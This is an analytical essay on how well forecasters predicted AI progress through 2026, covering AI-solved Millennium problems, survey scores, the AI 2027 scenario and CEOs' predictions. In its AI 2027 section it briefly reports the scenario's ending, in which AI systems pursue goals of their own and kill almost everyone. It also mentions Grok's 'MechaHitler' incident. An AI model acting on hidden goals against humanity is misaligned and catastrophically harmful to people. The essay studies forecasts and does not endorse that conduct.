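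On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time, and a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. A week earlier, OpenAI had set its model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said of the attempt (quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026).

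*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. It also reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long in Lean, that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

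### Who forecast what

Forecasts of these events are easy to compare wrongly because they differ on whether AI must solve the problem alone and whether a journal must publish the proof, which may take years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. Metaculus's *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires AI to work alone and the result to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* also requires publication but accepts any solver. Metaculus's main question on the Riemann hypothesis doesn't depend on AI either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that question's last forecast before the proof, along with one that Claude made.

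| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts survey) | December 2024 | AI could solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | Median of about 2054 |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | July 2025 | AI breakthroughs in mathematics | Predicted them |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies | In reply to Schmidt | The same | "Pure fantasy" |
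| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, 18 forecasters | August 2025 | AI alone solves a Millennium problem and a journal publishes the proof | Median of August 2035 |
| Metaculus, 61 forecasters | November 2025 | Anyone solves another Millennium problem | Median of September 2031 |
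| Manifold, 16 traders | February 2026 | Anyone proves the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 and a journal publishes the proof | 25% |
| Terence Tao, mathematician | October 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis is solved | 2050 |
| Metaculus, main Riemann question | November 2026 | Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | 2035 |
| Claude | November 2026 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window | 0.05% |

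The AI researchers made the clearest error. They expected the task to become feasible in about 30 years, but OpenAI's system showed that it was feasible in September 2026, less than two years after their forecast. Because their question was only about feasibility, it can be resolved without journal publication or a prize committee's decision.

LEAP's forecasts are harder to judge because the Clay Mathematics Institute must recognise the solution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains the rules in an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP. A solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Nothing published in 2026 can meet those conditions by the end of 2027. The experts' 10% for that date will therefore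 count as slightly too high, even though AI solved a Millennium problem more than a year before the deadline. Mayland, who had read the rules, gave 2%.

The 2030 forecast is still open. Experts and superforecasters both gave medians of just over 20%, and Mayland gave 40%. Navier–Stokes could qualify in late 2028 at the earliest. The institute took more than seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, so the result may depend more on its committee than on AI.

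The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) made a similarly ambiguous forecast in January 2026, predicting that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI had proved dozens of theorems, the blog first judged that the forecast had clearly failed, then reconsidered and was less certain.

The Riemann forecasts didn't depend on who found the proof, which was a joint effort. Alpöge says, in an account that Mowshowitz quotes, that he chose the line of attack, combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The few traders on Manifold thought a proof by 2028 was unlikely, but they correctly rated a collaboration between people and AI as the most likely source, at 20%, compared with 3% for AI alone and 1.7% for people alone.

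Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Marcus had already accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. A dismissal without a probability or a date can't be scored, but "pure fantasy" is hard to reconcile with something that happened within about a year. Todd, who credits Schmidt as one of the few to see the progress coming, had given a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

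Claude's forecast was the most extreme in the table, even allowing for its short window. At a constant rate, a 0.05% chance of a proof in 40 days would take about 150 years to reach 50%. The Metaculus date of 2035 implies roughly 0.8% for the same 40 days, yet Claude described anything above 0.5% as "badly miscalibrated". Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake was to ignore the evidence in the question itself, since people seldom ask whether someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis in the next six weeks unless they have heard something.

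### The reasons for expecting a long wait

In written explanations of their low forecasts, many LEAP members pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution between September 2025 and the end of 2030 is about 19%, almost exactly the panel's median. Mayland thought even that rate was too high, because the problems were on average about a century old when the prize began.

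This was a sensible use of a base rate drawn entirely from human mathematicians' work. It would have worked if they had remained the only ones solving the problems, but the question was whether AI would start solving them too.

Other low forecasters argued that research is a different kind of work from the tests AI had passed. An Olympiad problem takes a gifted teenager an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. They also noted that AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. The distinction between research and tests was common among mathematicians after the Olympiad, and it was one of Todd's reasons for his 7%, since he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. The distinction was real, but AI went from Olympiad gold to Navier–Stokes in only 14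 months.

The most confident sceptics thought the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs", and perhaps "entirely new architectures" for AI. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet on a milder version of this view in March 2025. He offered three-to-one odds that AI would not be able, by 2030, to write on its own a number theory paper as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*. Offering those odds makes sense only if you think the chance is below 25%. He conceded in August 2026 because he expected such a paper very soon, though none had yet appeared.

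Litt's explanation in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* is more useful than the concession. In 2025 the models already had far more mathematical knowledge than any person but did no good research, so he inferred that they lacked some necessary abilities. Some of those abilities were easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models' superhuman strengths elsewhere could make up for their absence. He still thought their best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".

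In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* argued that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", a claim that aged badly within weeks. The same distinction applies here. The claim may have been true of the whole job, but it was a poor guide to whether AI could solve a famous problem, because solving one doesn't require every skill a professor has.

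Early signs also went against the argument from new concepts. In May, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that mathematicians had begun to see glimpses of original thought in AI proofs, such as surprising connections between subfields. And Claude is a language model, the type of system the sceptics thought would have to be replaced.

Forecasters who gave high numbers relied heavily on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A different company solved it about 20 months after his statement. Most LEAP forecasters who gave low numbers either didn't mention the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them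 quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away" from AI saying anything serious about the Millennium problems. Mayland, whose forecast was twice the panel's median, called the Hassabis statement his biggest influence.

### Stale forecasts and tiny crowds

Some of the platform forecasts in the table are weak evidence of what informed people believed. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date. He thinks the crowd's real expectation for the Riemann hypothesis was somewhat earlier than 2035, but well after 2026. The displayed date had been in the 2040s as recently as July, so the forecasters who did update were moving it quickly.

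The small number of forecasters is a more serious problem. In January 2025, Metaculus showed a median of December 2033 for an AI system solving a Millennium problem alone, based on 14 people. By August it showed August 2035, based on 18. The predicted date slipped by 20 months while AI was getting much better at mathematics, but the few new forecasters could have caused the whole change. In July 2025, the 53 traders in Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave AI a 31% chance of solving one by the end of 2029. The 46 traders in an almost identical Manifold market gave it 55%, so any claim about what "the markets" expected could use either figure.

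Neither complaint applies to the larger surveys. More than a thousand AI researchers took part in the December 2024 survey, and LEAP gathered answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public within a month. Tao's 2050 date wasn't stale either, since he suggested it about a month before the proof.

The larger crowds on the platforms also made some correct forecasts. On Metaculus, 73 people gave a 1% chance on *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa with a July 2025 deadline. In Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, 178 traders put the chance of a proof by the end of 2025 at 1%. Neither event happened. These were easy questions, but counting only the forecasts that AI overtook would make the bias look larger than it was.

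### One surprise or several

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. One development, AI systems that can do research mathematics, accounts for most of them, so treating each as a separate forecasting failure would exaggerate how wrong the forecasters were.

Counting the forecasts by date is better, since two forecasts that cover the same months can fail because of the same news, but forecasters who have already absorbed that news should not keep erring in the same direction. The tournament participants forecast the Olympiad in 2022 and were too slow. LEAP's experts knew about the gold medal when they gave a 20% chance of a recognised Millennium solution by 2030. In Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, traders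 raised the chance that AI alone would solve one of the listed conjectures before 2027 from 13% in December 2025 to 29% in April 2026. Tao and the Metaculus crowd gave their dates for the Riemann hypothesis after Navier–Stokes, and the final Metaculus date also came after the 722 manuscripts of October.

On at least three occasions, then, forecasters had seen the latest advance and still expected the next one to take much longer. The evidence would be stronger if the same people had erred each time. Superforecasters did adjust between the first two occasions. In 2022 they considered Olympiad gold about a quarter as likely as experts did, but by 2025 the two groups had the same median forecast for a Millennium problem.

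The problems may have been easier than anyone thought, in which case the forecasters misjudged mathematics more than AI. This is plausible for any single problem, and for most of 2026 a sceptic could argue that AI was solving the famous problems that happened to suit it. It is less plausible for a third of the best-known open problems, including the most famous one. djbinder also found no sign that AI had mainly been finding counterexamples, which are often easier to produce than proofs.

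People had named these problems as a test that AI was unlikely to pass soon long before it did well at mathematics, so the choice of this field does not rest only on hindsight. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that AI solving Millennium problems would be "the time to panic". But mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check a proof, as some of LEAP's more optimistic members pointed out in 2025. An error about how fast AI would improve at mathematics may therefore carry over to programming, where tests also give quick answers, but much less to work where nobody can tell for years whether the result was right.

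## Forecasters who expected fast progress: the 2025 AI Digest survey and AI 2027

If any forecasters show change bias, it should be those who expected AI to transform the world within a few years. Two sets of their forecasts can now be partly checked. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, asked its readers what would happen in 2025. In April 2025 a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI overtakes people at every intellectual task by about the end of 2027.

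### The AI Digest survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, whereas the median forecast among researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 was 2047. Three quarters of the AI Digest respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

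The table gives the values respondents saw, their median forecasts for the end of 2025, and the results. The last two rows show the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Change ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
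| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Public concern | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 6.6 |

These enthusiasts forecast the benchmarks well. Their forecasts were almost exactly right for two of the five benchmarks, too low for two and too high for one. LEAP's experts were much too low on FrontierMath, even though they answered half a year later and had more information.

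Some of the starting values were out of date, and correcting them increases the two largest benchmark errors, which are in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model midway through the survey, with a score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. From that starting value, respondents expected a rise of 16 points, but the actual rise was 9, a ratio of 1.8. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that a US government institute had already measured 45% on Cybench for OpenAI's earlier o1 model, but the organisers didn't know this when they told respondents that the record was 35%. The corrected ratio for Cybench is 0.46.

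The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was also partly luck. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it, and these errors offset each other in the combined median.

Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts often said the benchmark looked hard, without extrapolating its trend. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, which would attract scrutiny. For SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were training models specifically for it, and that scores tend to rise quickly in the middle of a benchmark's range. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound, and it can't fully explain why the score stopped near 81%. Faulty questions seem an unlikely cause, since the models Epoch has tested have together solved 87% of the problems.

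### Revenue and public concern

Respondents expected the three companies' revenue to grow by $11.3 billion, and it grew by $25.7 billion. For something that multiplies every year, a fairer comparison uses growth rates, which means taking logarithms:

ln(16 / 4.7) / ln(30.4 / 4.7) = 0.66

The starting value was wrong here too, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of the year, the total was about $6.4 billion. Respondents would probably have raised their forecasts if they had known this. Multiplying the corrected figure by 3.4, the growth they expected, gives $21.8 billion.

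| Starting value and forecast | Ratio in dollars | Ratio on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| $4.7 billion, forecast $16 billion | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| $6.4 billion, forecast $16 billion | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| $6.4 billion, forecast $21.8 billion | 0.64 | 0.79 |

The size of the error varies by a factor of two depending on the method, but every method shows status quo bias. Some respondents may have given total revenue for 2025 instead of annualised revenue at the end of the year, and the total would be lower. Epoch AI doubts this explains much of the error. Of the 33 people who gave reasons, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and two clearly meant the total for the year. Many assumed revenue would double or triple, but it rose almost fivefold.

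The 80% intervals that some respondents gave show the same pattern. Such intervals should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of them did, but on revenue only 58% did.

Public concern is the only item on which respondents greatly overestimated change. The ratio is 3.3 even on a log scale, and a no-change forecast would have been much closer. A few people expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the top problem, because they thought job losses and safety worries would push it up the list. In a poll of 1,000 people, the rise from 0.38% to 0.625% is only a change from about four people to about six. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a small round number.

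Companies and individuals were paying for AI much sooner than the enthusiasts expected, while the public was slower than they expected to see it as a national problem. These results don't fit the usual view that enthusiasts are right about test scores and too hopeful about practical use. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the survey, likewise writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and "much too bearish" about revenue.

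Expecting HLMI soon made little difference to accuracy within the group. People who expected it by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest and scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions, but the difference in scores could easily be due to chance. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three members of the project who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did best on Cybench and public concern, and worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high. Staff who did badly could have kept their names private, so these ranks may overstate how well the team did.

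### OpenAI's risk levels

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical.

| Risk | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
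| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The probabilities for the three questions with known outcomes add up to 1.55 expected events. All three events happened, giving a change ratio of 0.52. This is only weak evidence of status quo bias. If the questions were independent, unbiased forecasters would see all three events happen about 12% of the time, and the chance is probably higher because the questions are closely related.

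The weapons forecast was the only one that gave the actual outcome less than a 50% chance. Many respondents argued that AI couldn't invent truly new threats, which Epoch AI thinks was correct. But OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered models that give meaningful help to someone with basic training, and respondents hadn't expected that. The higher rating is also debatable evidence of real ability. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that Anthropic raised its safeguards because it "could not rule out" the danger, and that OpenAI was describing what it expected of upcoming models. That objection is worth taking seriously because few beginners in the laboratory trial succeeded, even with AI. Respondents were wrong at least partly because they underestimated the companies' caution.

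### How the authors of *AI 2027* grade it

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. Early in 2027 they can do nearly all of the leading company's programming, and AI then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives within about a year. The story has two endings. In the one the writers thought more likely, the AI systems turn out to have goals of their own and kill almost everyone in 2030.

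In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's numbers for 2025 with what happened in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated a pace for each quantity, where 1 means the quantity changed as fast as in the story and 0.5 means it changed half as fast. They then averaged the paces within each category and combined the categories, which gave about 65%. For a quantity that moves steadily, the pace is 1 divided by the change ratio, so 65% corresponds to a ratio of about 1.5.

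The pace of progress can also be used to re-date later events in AI 2027. In the scenario, the takeoff (the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence) runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it somewhat later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

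| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Revenue was slightly ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and most measures of computing power were about on pace. SWE-bench Verified was the clearest case of change bias. AI 2027 predicted a rise of 13 points in a few months, but the score rose only 2.5, a change ratio of about 5. Whether time horizons grew faster or slower than predicted depends on which forecast is used. At an 80% success rate, they grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from AI 2027's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a graph that was published alongside the scenario and contained an error.

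The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI software research, which drives the second half of the story. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that this score mostly reflects a mistake about the starting point. They had thought AI was already a considerable help in early 2025, but they lowered that estimate after a trial by METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By the end of 2025, they thought AI was about as useful as they had originally believed it was at the start of the year. In their view, they had the rate of increase about right but the level too high throughout. The speed-up is also their own educated guess, since nobody can observe it directly.

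The headline number depends on how the predictions are weighted. It gives each category equal weight so that the seven predictions about computing power, out of 15 in total, don't dominate. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% of the story's pace, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Revenue was even further ahead of the story. Todd notes that the story has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The valuations of AI companies had also caught up, after growing at only 44% of the story's pace in 2025. But the two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because the AI Futures Project had dropped its old predictions about benchmarks,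 including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and about computing power.

The largest error in the August grading was in the forecast of public concern. *AI 2027* had used a survey measure similar to AI Digest's, and that measure showed no increase. The authors wondered whether they should have chosen a different one, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. They may be right, since people can worry a lot about AI without ranking it above the economy or immigration. But forecasters who look for a new measure only after the old one contradicts them will tend to find one that supports the forecast.

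### Events and politics in the story

AI 2027's authors graded most of its descriptions of 2025 as correct. It said that AI assistants would book and buy things for people but struggle to find many users, and that coding agents would start to change programmers' work. Some of its predictions were easy, such as the one that companies would have written rules for their models' behaviour, which they already had at the time.

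Other descriptions in AI 2027 were wrong or doubtful. AI 2027 gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but its authors later estimated that the top American companies were at most two months apart. It also said that chatbots would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless a user prompted them. xAI's Grok then called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed, and the authors weren't sure how to count the incident.

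In AI 2027, China's government merges the country's AI projects and concentrates its computing power in mid-2026. As far as its authors could tell, this hadn't happened. AI 2027 was closer on technology. It put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the actual gap was about seven months. The forecast of a steady gap required only that existing trends continue, while the forecast of a national programme depended on a government deciding to start one by a certain date.

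### Why a modal scenario can't be scored like a median forecast

*AI 2027* was not meant as a median forecast, so a pace of 65% or 75% is weaker evidence of change bias than it looks. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the year he thought most likely, while his median had already moved to 2028. The other authors had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20% chance that progress would be at least that fast. The team kept 2027 partly because rewriting everything for a later year would have taken a lot of work.

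The mode and the median differ because a future invention can't arrive before today but could arrive much later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the forecaster gives a 75% chance to AGI coming after 2027. If it comes in 2029, a story based on the mode will be two years early even though the forecaster's median was exactly right. Similarly, an unbiased forecaster who writes a story at the 80th percentile for speed should expect reality to be slower four times out of five.

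This defence is limited. It explains why the overall pace was below 1, but the authors also treat that pace as evidence about the future and shift their dates accordingly. And it can be used to excuse almost any result, unless the authors say beforehand how much slower than the scenario they expect progress to be.

In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland explained that always writing down the most likely next event produces a story in which too little happens. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer using this method would always leave it out, even though the chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 63%. This would build status quo bias into even a story about very fast change. Lifland thought the team probably hadn't included enough strange events. However, each added event would be unlikely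 on its own and would give critics something to attack.

Critics also doubt that the early predictions are good evidence about the later ones. A reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which things go on fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Getting the first story right doesn't imply that the second is right too. This is a good objection to relying on the 65% or the 75%, since nearly everything the authors could grade until late 2026 came from the first story.

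### The authors' own dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have also stated their medians for years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects them up to January 2026. The dates are for AGI, which AI Futures Project defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The figures for April 2026 follow from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

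| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The results of the revision test differ by period. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row, by 29 years in all, which is the pattern status quo bias would produce. He has explained his early caution by saying that he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards short timelines, and that he corrected for this.

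In 2025 Kokotajlo's revisions reversed direction, toward later dates. His median moved from 2027 to 2028, then to the end of 2029, to 2030 and to December 2030, a total shift of about three and a half years. A year passing without AGI would normally account for at most one of those years. The rest reflected evidence against fast timelines and suggests change bias at the start of 2025. Several newspapers then exaggerated the shift by comparing the old mode of 2027 with the new median, and some wrote as if the team had been confident about 2027.

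In April 2026 both forecasters reversed direction again. Kokotajlo moved his date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons, and Kokotajlo had cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

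The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to a METR study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

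Less than three months before the METR report, the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 was under 4% in Kokotajlo's version of the team's model. In the percentile test, the outcome is therefore above the 96th percentile of that forecast, so even forecasters known for expecting extreme change had expected too little. The same quantity, the help AI gives to AI research, had been the furthest behind schedule in February.

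How much this surprise matters depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this. How much of the speedup is due to AI remains a guess.

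Kokotajlo's dates have moved later and then earlier, and he is now roughly back where he was when *AI 2027* came out. The team gives a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AGI as they define it will arrive before 2028. The large swings in both directions look more like strong responses to the latest evidence than one persistent bias, and the newest dates could be another overshoot. The definition of the forecast also changed. Since August, the team has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically possible, which gives earlier dates than a forecast that allows for government intervention.

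*Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other forecasters who moved their dates earlier after reading the same METR report, and many sceptics who did not.

### Two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo had written a similar story in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed. His blog post "What 2026 Looks Like" described the next five years of AI. Alexander, who is not a neutral judge, thinks it reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years up to 2025. The errors he lists include two events that Kokotajlo expected too late. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected one effect on society too early, a wave of AI-written propaganda that had not come by 2025.

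Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected companies to spend enormous sums on data centres. Spending has grown even faster than he predicted. His clearest mistake was expecting open models, which anyone can download and run, to fade as the leading American companies kept their methods secret. By mid-2026, the best Chinese open models were only a few months behind. He also expected the US government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, which could still happen.

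## Statements by the leaders of AI companies

Leaders of AI companies usually make predictions in interviews or blog posts, without giving a probability or saying what would count as success. Whether a prediction came true therefore often depends on how one interprets a few words. The AI Futures Project publishes its median forecasts and grades its own scenario, but company leaders rarely do either, although far more people hear their predictions.

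### AI writing 90% of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or between June and September 2025. He added that in twelve months, or March 2026, it might be writing "essentially all of the code". The quotations are from the Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

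In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, 18 months after the talk. Anthropic may have passed 90% earlier, so the forecast was at most 12 to 15 months late for the company's own code.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests experience inside Anthropic. But the interviewer had asked about AI's effect on employment in general, and most listeners would have taken "the code" to mean the software industry's. If he meant the industry's code, Anthropic's figure isn't enough to judge the forecast, because a company that builds coding models will adopt them sooner than a bank or a hospital. AI Forecast Ledger counts the forecast as missed, and on any broad reading of "the code" it did miss its date.

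The 90% also depends on what one counts. If AI makes 90 code changes of ten lines each and people make ten changes of 200 lines each, AI has made 90% of the changes but written only 31% of the lines. In the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), the 90% refers to Claude's own code. The AI share can also rise without people writing less code. If programmers who write 100 lines a day by hand start adding 900 lines from AI, the AI share goes from zero to 90%.

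In the same answer, Amodei said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. The forecast was therefore about who writes the code, while his later warning was about entry-level jobs. Anthropic's figure of "over 90%" could mean 91% or 99%, so it doesn't show whether his second forecast, "essentially all", had come true even six months after its deadline.

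### Agents joining the workforce

In a January 2025 blog post, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" in 2025 and significantly change what companies produce. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, soon said that ChatGPT would do tasks for people, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes both men in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* and argues that AI agents did not join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger reaches the same conclusion.

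However, Altman's sentence is hard to prove wrong, because "may" allows for failure and "the first" agents could be a handful at two or three companies. The AI Futures Project made a similar prediction for 2025, that coding agents would begin to change programmers' work, and graded it as correct.

OpenAI's own staff provide a fairer test, since they had early access to the best agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that at the start of 2026 its median researcher still used coding agents "only in modest amounts". By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices. In the research organisation, agents' total running time exceeded humans' total working time only after the start of June, and by mid-August it was 3.1 times as long. An agent can run for eight hours without producing anything useful, so running time is not a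 measure of output. But if agents joined OpenAI's research workforce in any strong sense, it was around June 2026, about 17 months after Altman's post and half a year after his deadline.

### AI smarter than any human

In April 2024 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, predicted that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, notes that Musk had earlier given 2029 as the date for full artificial general intelligence.

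The end of 2025 passed without such a system, and Musk changed the date several times.

| When he said it | Musk's claim | Date he gave |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | AI ahead of people in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |
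| November 2026 | "Unequivocal super intelligence" | Already here |

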